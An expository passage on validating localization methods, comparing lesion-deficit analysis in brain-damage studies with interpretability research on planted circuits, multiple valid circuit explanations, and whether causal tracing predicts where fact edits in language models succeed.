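Multivariate methods consider damage to all the voxels or areas together. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) stresses that the main reason to use them is the structure of the lesions, not the complexity of the brain. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary disease that destroys single voxels at random. With enough patients, testing each voxel separately would then work well, even for a function that depends on several areas. Ablating components of a neural network one at a time is similar, since it avoids the patterns of joint damage that blood vessels produce in the brain.

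Xu and colleagues tested a support vector machine, a multivariate method that learns weights for all voxels at once. They fitted it to 407 of the scans and used it to predict the imaginary deficits of the other 174 patients. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen impaired patient above a randomly chosen unimpaired one. For the two areas linked to neglect, the support vector machine scored 0.979 and the standard method 0.960. For two areas linked to naming pictures, the scores were 0.984 and 0.900. But predicting a deficit is easier than locating its cause, because damage to an irrelevant area can predict the deficit well if it usually accompanies damage to the area responsible.

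Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, directly tested whether lesion methods locate functions correctly. Using the same 581 patients, they divided the cortex into 41 areas and simulated functions that depended on one or two of them. In the two-area cases, the function could require both areas, either area could substitute for the other, or the areas could inhibit each other. Two methods that test each area separately attributed substantial roles to several wrong areas, even when only one area mattered and even after correction for lesion size. Two multivariate methods, one of them based on Shapley values, were considerably more accurate.

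The comparison may overstate the accuracy of the multivariate methods. In many of the simulations, Zavaglia and colleagues trained these methods in two or three ways and kept the more accurate results. If they judged accuracy against the simulation's invented answer, researchers with real patients could not do the same. One member of the team had also helped develop the Shapley method for lesion studies.

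Results from other simulations are less clear. Zavaglia and colleagues cite a study in which eight multivariate methods did not clearly outperform five methods that test each location separately. In another study, a method related to the support vector machine also shifted results along the blood vessels. The evidence that the standard method is biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular alternative corrects the bias.

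### Networks with a planted circuit

Interpretability researchers can build a network whose workings they know, for example by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. Miller and colleagues compared methods of finding circuits on a tiny model made this way. But compiled weights look very different from trained weights, so a method that succeeds on compiled models might fail on ordinary ones.

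*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. During training, the researchers swap the activation of a circuit component between two inputs and adjust the weights until the output changes as it would under the intended algorithm. They also swap the activations of components outside the circuit and train the model to keep its output unchanged. This produces ordinary-looking weights that implement a known circuit.

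In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, methods did not perfectly recover even a circuit that had been planted in the network. Such tests may still be easier than real cases, because the network is trained so that components outside the circuit have almost no effect. An ordinary network may contain backup components or several routes to the same answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They did not build a known mechanism into the networks, and they checked every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits in the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

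XOR itself shows how two interpretations can fit equally well:

$$(A \text{ or } B)\text{ and not }(A \text{ and } B) \;=\; (A \text{ and not } B)\text{ or }(B \text{ and not } A)$$

Two algorithms can go through different steps and still always give the same answer. Checking the intermediate steps can sometimes show which one a network uses, but Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed such checks in the same network. More precise ablations would not have helped, because the researchers had already tested every candidate explanation. A researcher who wants a single explanation needs a further criterion, such as simplicity or success at predicting the results of new interventions.

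### Does finding a fact predict where to edit it?

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues add noise to the subject of a sentence, then restore layers to find which ones bring back the right answer. If those layers store the fact, they should also be the best place to change it. Editing the model's weights can test this prediction.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts which layers are best to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. With the editing method ROME, the choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results explained only about 0.1 percentage points more. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of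 where tracing had located the fact.

The researchers also tried editing tasks closer to tracing. In one, the edit had to make the model give the original answer even though noise had disrupted the subject. Tracing results were somewhat more useful for these tasks, but they explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone.

These results refute the assumption that tracing shows where an edit will work best. The tracing results could still be correct, because restoring a layer's activation may bring back the answer even if an edit elsewhere overrides it, perhaps through one of Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions. For the same reason, facts may still have a location.

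In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a case in which successful edits seemed to confirm where a model represents a behaviour. But the best edits they found at randomly chosen places could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of location unless edits elsewhere do worse.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited the components that look up a fact about a subject, instead of those that most affect the final answer. These edits held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question, and it was harder to retrain the models to give the old answer. Locating components can thus help with editing if researchers identify what the components do and test more than whether the answer changes.
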